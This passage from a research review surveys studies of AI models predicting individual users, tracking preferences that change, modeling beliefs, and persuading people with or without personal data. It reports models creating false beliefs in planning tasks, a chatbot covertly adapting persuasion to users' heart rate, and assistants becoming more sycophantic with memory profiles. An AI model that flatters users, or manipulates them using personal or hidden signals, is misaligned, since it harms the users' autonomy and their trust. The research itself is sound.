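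The games gave a different result. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 when it had demographic facts and 0.29 when it had the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' second attempts differed from their first by only 0.21, so they had stable habits that Claude missed. Its simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake, and predicting that behavior matters most in a case like the bank loan.

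### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a model that has extensive data about one real person and answers on that person's behalf. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

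Accuracy was defined as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, a model with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full twin scored 0.748. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

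A model may get a high score of this kind just by roughly predicting what most people answer. Peng and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each question, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. The average correlation was 0.20 for full twins, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. The 500 answers helped tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them.

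These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, most likely because of the choice of questions. The interviews covered politics, family and religion, as does the General Social Survey, whereas the twins had to predict reactions to new situations that their 500 questions had not covered. In an earlier test on questions held back from the original questionnaire, the same twins' accuracy was 88% of the participants' own consistency. The newer model in the 2026 interview study may also explain part of the difference. A system can evidently have a lot of information about someone's opinions on one subject and still predict their responses on another little better than a stereotype would.

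### Preferences that change

Assistants with memory face a further problem because their users change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes the assistant to respond Socratically, with further questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct answers, but never says so. If the assistant keeps asking Socratic questions because it remembers her earlier preference, it misjudges what she wants now.

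The researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per user. Some life events changed a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event without stating the new preference. To make the changes realistic, the team followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that 17.5% of planned events shifted several related preferences by a large amount. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually suited the old preference.

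Random guessing would score 20%. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten models scored below 20%. Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. This removed cases where the obvious reply was right, so the scores are weak evidence of how often assistants misjudge their users in ordinary conversation.

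All 25 models picked the outdated reply in more than 25% of their mistakes, the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. The average was 29.2%. The models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and applying preferences, whether or not they had changed.

Li and colleagues also tested two recent models on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models often failed to infer the new preference from the event that led to it, but could use it once the user stated it. People can usually make this inference. Given the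 old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three human judges chose the intended new preference in 87% of the 60 cases they checked.

Memory features may not solve the problem. A search for text about the user's preferred style of conversation will not find a message about a promotion, because the two share few words. All five models tested with retrieval scored lower than they did when given the full history. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests memory systems for personal assistants, likewise finds that retrieval-based systems rarely supply the relevant preference at the moment of decision. Systems that keep preferences in a file do better at this, but they also apply preferences where they do not belong.

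### What another person believes

Psychologists developed the false-belief test in the 1980s to study theory of mind in children. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The child has to predict where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. To answer correctly, the child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true.

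Language models passed written versions of this test early on. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), one study found that GPT-3.5 answered 93% of such questions correctly, about as well as a nine-year-old. When other researchers made small changes to the stories, accuracy dropped sharply, which suggested that the models had partly learned the test's usual pattern.

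Newer tests are harder for a model to pass just because it has seen similar ones. Some add another layer of belief, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Others use conversations, such as a negotiation in which the model has to work out what each side wants. ExploreToM generates stories from random sequences of actions, uses a program to track who has seen what, and searches for stories that models get wrong. In *OmniToM* (2026), which covers seven kinds of story, GPT-5 scored 73 to 87 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73 to 92 on the part about the content of characters' beliefs.

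High scores on stories show that a model can keep track of who knows what when the text lays out the facts. An assistant needs this ability, for instance to realize that a user who missed an email does not know that a meeting has moved. But a user differs from a character in a story in several ways:

- The story contains everything needed for the answer, whereas users leave much of what they know and want unsaid, and the assistant may have to ask.
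- The reader of a story has no effect on Sally, but every reply to a user can change what the user believes.
- A model can answer the marble question with a rule of thumb, that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing Sally's belief at all.

### From predicting beliefs to changing them

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turned ExploreToM from a reading test into a planning task. A model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It then moves people and objects until it meets the goal. For this goal, it could let Liam watch Ava enter the break room, send him out, and then move her.

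GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Both the models and the people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones.

Each task also had a question-and-answer version. On tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 did about equally well in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions. A score on a question-and-answer test can therefore greatly overstate one model's ability to influence beliefs and be about right for another. But the characters in these tasks had no wishes of their own, and the model always knew what they had seen.

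*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) removes that last advantage with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader must get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

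Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target favors C and likes safety and fast development. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the target also likes public trust, and the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and trust, the target will choose B. Revealing everything always loses the game, so the persuader has to select facts that fit what this target knows and wants.

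The target is a simple program that is unaffected by flattery or persistence. It answers questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but gives no information unless asked. In one condition, the persuader can see the target's knowledge and values from the start, and in the other it has to ask about them. A persuader that reveals six facts at random wins about 7.5% of games.

Human persuaders won 22% of games when the target's mind was visible and 29% when it was hidden. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% when it was visible, but did significantly worse than people when it was hidden. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern with OpenAI's later model o3, which won 65% of games when the target's mind was visible and 6% when it was hidden.

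The transcripts suggest this happened because o3 tended to talk before it had found out enough. In games with a hidden target, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. The pattern could reflect a weak grasp of how beliefs and desires lead to choices, but Moore and colleagues note that it could also come from poor planning over several steps or from the target's unnatural reticence. The model dates from April 2025, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

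o3 did better when people replaced the program as targets. When the targets played assigned roles and their views were hidden, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%, though the difference was not statistically significant. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game. People volunteered information that the program would not have revealed, and they were willing to go along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

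In a final experiment, the targets acted on their own values. o3 won 43% of games without information about the target and 94% when it could see the target's answers to a short survey. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. MindGames tests whether a model can find out what it needs to know about someone, but a model may persuade real people without finding this out, so success with them does not prove that it has this ability.

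Training a model to do better on story-based tests of theory of mind may not make it a better assistant. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, applied four techniques that raise scores on such tests to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. In simulated conversations about mathematics, coding and document editing, none of the techniques brought a statistically significant improvement. In emotional support conversations, GPT-4o's ratings for qualities such as empathy showed statistically significant but small gains. Two of the techniques lowered Llama's ratings for safety and ethics. One hundred people also compared the replies, and the improvements were often too subtle for them to notice.

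### How people judge inferences about themselves

Most of these tests compare a model's guess with a survey answer or a fact that researchers wrote into a simulation. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, instead asked people to judge inferences about themselves. They built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and uses them to infer things the person never stated, such as traits, relationships and goals. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users each looked through the results from their own history and rated about twelve inferences. The users chose half of these because they stood out, and the tool added others it had scored as highly sensitive.

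The participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate. This supports the method, but less strongly than a match with known facts would, because people readily accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. One of the paper's examples, that a user may feel pressure to work while sick, probably applies to most employees.

People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and some compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One woman learned that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't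 expected that anyone could draw it from her conversations.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered wrong and 15 that they considered right. In one of the wrong inferences, the tool took a detail from a job description that a user had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about the user. The 15 accurate inferences concerned matters such as gender identity, painful experiences and unpublished research. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences, and some wanted to limit who could use the accurate ones.

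Participants' comfort with an inference depended most on who would receive it. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside apps used it to take actions for the user. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had agreed to no such exchange with advertisers or outside apps.

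## Does knowing more about a person make AI more persuasive?

Information about a person helps a persuader only if it changes what the persuader should say or do. If the same argument works best on almost everyone, even a perfect user model adds little. To find out how much personalization adds, researchers have to compare the same AI model, under the same instructions, with and without information about its listener. Several well-known results on AI persuasion come from other comparisons, such as a personalized AI against a human.

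### Trials in which personalization helped

In an early study favoring personalization, Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to fit readers' psychological profiles (*The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, 2024). These messages outperformed untailored ones in four studies, according to a summary by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (*LLM-Generated Ads*, 2025). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024) mention a smaller advantage from another early experiment, in which ChatGPT reworded political ads to suit readers' personality traits.

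Salvi and colleagues' own experiment used live debates. American participants first stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The software then paired each of them with another participant or GPT-4 and gave the pair one of 30 propositions to debate, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each debate lasted ten minutes and included opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions. In the personalized conditions, one side could see the other's survey answers, and GPT-4 was instructed to tailor its arguments to them. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

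The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people. Those who debated GPT-4 with access to their data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a human (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the percentage increase in the number of people who changed their minds would be smaller than 81.2%. If 30% of people moved toward a human opponent, odds 81.2% higher would mean that about 44% moved toward GPT-4.

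This comparison mixes the effect of personalization with the effect of debating an AI. The preliminary results, from 820 people, help separate the two. Compared with a human opponent, GPT-4 raised the odds by 81.7% with the personal data and by 21.3% without it, though the second figure was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. With 150 debates in each of these conditions, the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

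Human debaters given the same six facts were not measurably more persuasive. Their opponents tended to move further from the debaters' position, but this was not statistically significant either. The topic may also matter. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) note in *Personalized to Persuade* that GPT-4's advantage appeared on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not strong ones.

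### Trials in which it added little

Hackenburg and Margetts reached a different result with the same family of models in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024). In a randomized experiment with 8,587 participants, they put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompt and had it write messages on political issues. As Salvi and colleagues summarize it, GPT-4 was broadly persuasive, but microtargeting made no significant difference.

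*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues recruited nearly 3,700 American adults for two surveys, one on immigration and one on what schools should teach. A language model argued against each participant's view. Some people read a generic paragraph, and others read one tailored to them using all the demographic data they had just provided. A third group debated the model for six turns. A fourth had a conversation based on motivational interviewing, a therapeutic technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and neither the tailored paragraph nor the conversations moved them further than the generic paragraph did.

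Some apparent evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive comes from studies that didn't compare personalized answers with unpersonalized ones. Lin and colleagues, whose work Yazan and colleagues review, ran three experiments in which a chatbot tailored its answers to every participant's political preferences. A later analysis of the results identified personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, the researchers added a group that received unpersonalized answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

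Costello and colleagues' well-known study of conspiracy theories has the same gap. Personalized conversations with an AI weakened the beliefs of 2,190 believers by about 20%, and the effect lasted for two months, according to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026). But every conversation meant to change their beliefs was personalized, so the study cannot show whether a standard set of counterarguments would have worked as well.

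The largest trial is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers 19 language models and 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. They then talked with a model that tried to change their mind, for seven turns and nine minutes on average, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers tested three ways of personalizing:

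1. They added the participant's rating and explanation to the model's prompt.
2. They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
3. They gave the same information to a reward model, which predicted which of 12 or 20 possible replies would persuade this person most.

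Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The table compares the effect of personalization with that of other changes Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
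| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, used with open-weight models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalization added roughly as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

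Under two of the instructions, the model had to tailor its argument to the listener without any data about them. In moral reframing, the model appeals to the person's core values, and in deep canvassing, it draws out their views before it argues. Both were significantly less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, originally reported 76,977 participants. *Science* corrected its account of the sample size in February 2026, so it is safer to read the figure as a count of responses than of different people. Either way, the trial is large enough to show that the average gain was probably above zero and well below 1 point.

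### The most that targeting can gain

A short formula shows why the gain can be small even when people differ. Let e(m, z) be the number of points by which message m moves a person with traits z. A persuader who knows everyone's traits can send each person the message that works best on them. A persuader who knows nothing about individuals can still send everyone the message with the highest average effect. The difference between the two is the most that microtargeting can gain from a given set of messages:

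gain = E[max_m e(m, z)] − max_m E[e(m, z)]

E is the average over all people, and max_m is the value for the best message. As an invented example, suppose there are two groups of equal size and two messages.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Message 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| The best message for each group | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Message 1 is the best single message, with an average effect of 9 points. Perfect targeting raises the average to 9.5. Group A still gets message 1, so the whole gain comes from group B, where each person moves by one more point.

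If the persuader puts 20% of each group in the wrong group, group A moves by 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 points on average, and group B by 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8. The overall average is 9.1, so the gain falls by four-fifths, to 0.1 points. At an error rate of 25%, the gain is zero, and above that the persuader would do better to send everyone message 1. Errors of this size are realistic, since Llama 3.3 misjudged some groups of ChatGPT users far more often than that.

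The gain from targeting depends on whether different messages work best for different people, which is different from whether some people are easier to persuade than others. If message 1 worked best for both groups, targeting would gain nothing, even if that message moved group A by 10 points and group B by only 2.

Targeting helps most when a message that attracts one group repels another. Suppose two groups are the same size, and message 1 moves group A by 10 points and group B by −6, while message 2 does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone has an average effect of 2 points, while sending each group the message that attracts it has an effect of 10. A politician who has made hundreds of statements might have many that attract some voters and repel others. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny suggests that an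 AI tool could show each voter only the statement closest to that voter's values.

### Donations, advertisements and advice

People can change their opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so Caffier and colleagues tested whether personalization affects what people do with money. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. They could keep a ten-cent bonus or donate some or all of it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, and others addressed the participant's own group, one of 24 defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. The rest deliberately addressed the wrong group, so an older, religious, conservative man might see a post for young, secular, left-wing women.

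In the first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic posts received 11.1%, a significant difference worth about a quarter of a cent per post. Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments, so better AI writing cannot explain the change. The human-written posts in the second experiment were new. Ordinary Americans competing for a prize wrote them, and they wrote the personalized ones for people like themselves. The better result may have come from these posts or from differences between the two samples.

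In the second experiment, personalizing GPT-4.5's posts did not make participants rate them as more persuasive, but targeting the wrong group lowered their ratings. Participants rated its generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalized posts 4.93, and its posts for the wrong group 4.55. Targeting the wrong group made no significant difference to the ratings of human-written posts. GPT-4.5 may have followed the description of the audience more closely than people did, which would make a mismatch more noticeable.

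Advertisements offer some evidence that the choice of trait matters. Meguellati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an invented phone. One ad was aimed at people high in openness (which includes interest in new ideas) and another at people high in neuroticism (which includes a tendency to worry). Four hundred people each rated one of these ads or a human-written equivalent. For GPT-3.5's openness ad, people with the matching personality trait rated their intention to buy 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.69 for people without it. For its neuroticism ad, people with the matching trait gave a lower average rating than others, 3.77 compared with 4.15, but the difference was not significant.

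The experiment had no generic ad and compared different people's reactions to the same ad, but people high in openness may just be keener on new phones. In a second study with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues dropped personalization and used general techniques such as expert endorsement. Participants preferred the AI-made ad to the human-made one 59.1% of the time, so an AI can evidently write a strong ad without knowing anything about the viewer.

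To study advice on a subject nobody had an opinion about yet, Yazan and colleagues told 407 British participants about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but it told some participants that it would explain the arguments in terms of their background, and added analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers call this contextualization. They also varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

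The neutral assistant without contextualization was the most persuasive. It lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, than an assistant that used only contextualization or only warmth. An assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the neutral one without contextualization. Neither contextualization nor warmth, alone or together, detectably changed what people decided. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

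Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the argument, since they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget. The tailoring may also have looked like an attempt to persuade. Because the assistant announced the tailoring, the result may not apply to a system that adapts without telling the user.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A persuader might also use signals people do not know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements from the headset at every turn and had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its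 tone without mentioning the signals. The participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. They moved toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without. These differences are large compared with those in the political trials, but the sample was very small, and the confidence interval for the 0.57-point difference runs from 0.06 to 1.07.

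It is also unclear whether information about the person caused the effect, because Wei and colleagues turned on the signals and the instructions to adapt at the same time. The chatbot's style also changed. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with the signals, compared with 92% without them, and a more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive with anyone. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the chatbot the same instructions but someone else's heartbeat. If it were just as persuasive, information about the person would not explain the effect.

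After participants learned about the signals, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. They always learned this halfway through the session, so the difference may have shrunk for other reasons, such as tiredness. The extra movement in people's opinions did not shrink significantly.

### Why the results differ

Pooling the studies has not yet resolved the conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalization. It came from the GPT-4 debates and covered 300 people.

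Some of the disagreement probably comes from the quality of the generic message. A weak generic message makes personalization look more useful than it is. If researchers in the two-group example had used message 2 as their generic message, they would have credited perfect targeting with 1.5 points, three times its real advantage over the best single message. Recent models can fill a standard argument with facts that persuade many people, which leaves less for personalization to add.

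The personal information used has often been poor. In the interview study described earlier, demographic facts barely helped Claude predict people's survey answers, so a persuader with the same facts will be little better at guessing which argument suits whom. In the Kellogg Insight article, Teeny calls demographic information too broad to be very useful and expects better results from people's values, beliefs and personality. This fits the positive results of Matz and colleagues, who used psychological profiles. Poor information does not fully explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found so little effect, because their models had each participant's own explanation of their opinion on the issue.

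A model without a profile can still learn about a person during a conversation, from what they say and what they object to, and adapt its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points therefore measure only what having information in advance added to whatever the model learned during the conversation, not the full value of user modeling. Some of the 2.94 points that GPT-4o gained from talking with people instead of sending them a message may have come from modeling them as they spoke.

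Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation, possibly because their messages and conversations all made the same basic arguments and differed only in presentation. The GPT-5.4 assistant's arguments were also the same for everyone. The formula suggests that personalization is more valuable when it changes which argument a person receives than when it only rewords it. This may be why information about the target helped OpenAI's o3 so much in MindGames, where the persuader's whole task was to choose which facts to reveal.

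Targeting may help more in selling products than in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that facts about a policy persuade many different people, whereas a feature that sells a product to one customer may put off another. Teeny gives the example of an advertiser who shows a fantasy film to a science fiction fan, who turns out to dislike dragons and elves. A seller can change the product it offers as well as the message. The experiments on advertisements and donations are too small and artificial to show how much these differences matter. Teeny thinks AI is, for now, more useful for deciding whom to show an advertisement than for personalizing its content.

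### What the trials have not tested

None of these experiments gave a model someone's real chat history. GPT-4 had six demographic facts in the debates, and GPT-5.4 had a job or field of study and some hobbies. The richest profiles in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial contained only a rating, a short explanation and nine other facts. A regular user of an AI assistant may have told it about months of illness, arguments and money trouble. Teeny notes that people write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, and that a chatbot could also prompt them to reveal information useful for targeting them.

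It is hard to predict how much such a history would add. Long interviews helped Claude predict survey answers, but the digital twins' 500 answers helped little with unfamiliar situations, and a new argument is more like an unfamiliar situation than a survey question. Unlike the interviews and the 500 answers, a chat history can show how the person responded to earlier advice and arguments.

A persuader with a long memory could learn from those responses. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that tries to persuade the same persona in recurring conversations over several years. It keeps four kinds of memory: what each conversation covered, how trusting and receptive the persona currently is, which strategies have worked, and how the persona negotiates and makes concessions. Such a system could try several messages on someone and record which worked best, instead of guessing from their age or politics.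 In most of the trials above, the persuader met each person only once.

Researchers also decide when a trial takes place and give every participant a message or conversation, whereas a real persuader can choose whom to approach and when. Suppose a message moves half of the population by 10 points and the other half by 2, and no other message works better on anyone. Personalizing the message would gain nothing. But if the persuader can contact only half of the people, choosing the more persuadable half moves each of them by 10 points, while choosing at random moves them by 6 on average. Choosing the right moment to approach someone can help in the same way.

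Most of the trials measured opinions immediately afterward, and the effects of AI persuasion can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the average effect of a conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Nobody has measured whether the extra effect of personalization fades at the same rate. More exposure does not guarantee a larger effect either, as the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) showed.

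Finally, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues would have found the same 0.43 points if personalization had moved one person in twenty by 8.6 points and had no effect on anyone else. Those few might be people in distress or short of money. A paid online survey about politics is unlikely to reach many of them when they are easiest to influence.

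## What does personalization do to users when nobody is trying to persuade them?

In the persuasion trials, the AI had instructions to change people's minds. Most people use an assistant for help, and the assistant has no side to argue. Personalization could still affect how much they tell it and how honestly it answers.

The best evidence about users themselves comes from *Tailored to you*, a randomized trial by researchers at Google DeepMind, who registered their main questions and analyses in advance. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing their relationships with a chatbot, for a total of 4,960 conversations. Each day had a set topic, such as planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of the chatbot:

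- The control version started afresh every day.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a description of the person, based on a long questionnaire about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events.

### Results of the five-day trial

Participants noticed the personalization, but it made little difference to most of what the researchers measured. The table shows how far the memory and survey groups differed from the control group, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

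| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from an AI | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Overall self-disclosure, as reported by participants | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Comfort with asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Willingness to act on its advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
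| Agreeing that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23* | −0.16* |

The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

The largest differences were in people's willingness to act on the advice, which was lower with personalization on the first day. The memory version had no information about its users then, and differed from the control version only in its instructions on how to personalize. Those instructions may therefore have made the advice less welcome, whatever information the chatbot had. People may also dislike advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but that explanation fits the memory version less well. By the fifth day, the survey group had made up about half of the difference.

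Participants in the two groups reported disclosing similar amounts, but an automated count of the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts in their messages rose faster from day to day in the memory group. The count averaged 3.34 in that group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People may, without noticing, reveal more to a chatbot that remembers them, which would give it more to remember.

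To test whether participants relied too much on AI, the researchers asked them to list uses for a paperclip and offered a bonus for each physically possible use. An AI assistant suggested 20 uses, ten of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Personalization did not lead people to accept more of the impossible suggestions, but the memory group accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more of the ten possible ones.

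Many attitudes changed in all three groups. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. By the end, they were also more accepting of friendships with AI and of telling it intimate things. After the researchers adjusted for earlier answers, participants' comfort with asking the chatbot for advice was 0.62 points higher than for friends and 0.66 points higher than for experts, on a seven-point scale. The survey group ended up about 0.3 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than the control group. This was the only effect of personalization on a preregistered outcome that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

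The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a file on its user seems more like a machine than one that remembers yesterday's conversation, and so less like a substitute for a person. The trial did not test that explanation. It also had no group that went without a chatbot for the five days, so it cannot show how much of the change the groups shared came from using one. Part of the apparent preference for the chatbot may come from a change in the question's wording. The researchers asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT before the trial, and about the chatbot participants had just used after it.

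### Agreeing with people who are in the wrong

People can enjoy an answer that flatters them, so their ratings may not reveal whether personalization makes an assistant less honest. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) instead examined the answers themselves in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using real conversations. They had 38 students from 11 US colleges use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual assistant, and each student sent it an average of 90 messages.

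The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was at fault. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

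| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's computer science department, Jain says the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

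For political explanations, the content did matter. Students read explanations of ten policy issues that models wrote with and without the students' history, and rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Having the history made no difference on average, but explanations came closer to a student's views when the model had inferred them correctly. On a four-point scale, explanations from a model with a very accurate picture of the student's politics scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than explanations from a model with no picture. This is some of the most direct evidence that deeper user modeling leads a model to tell people what they already think, although it covers only two older models.

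### Advisers and debating partners

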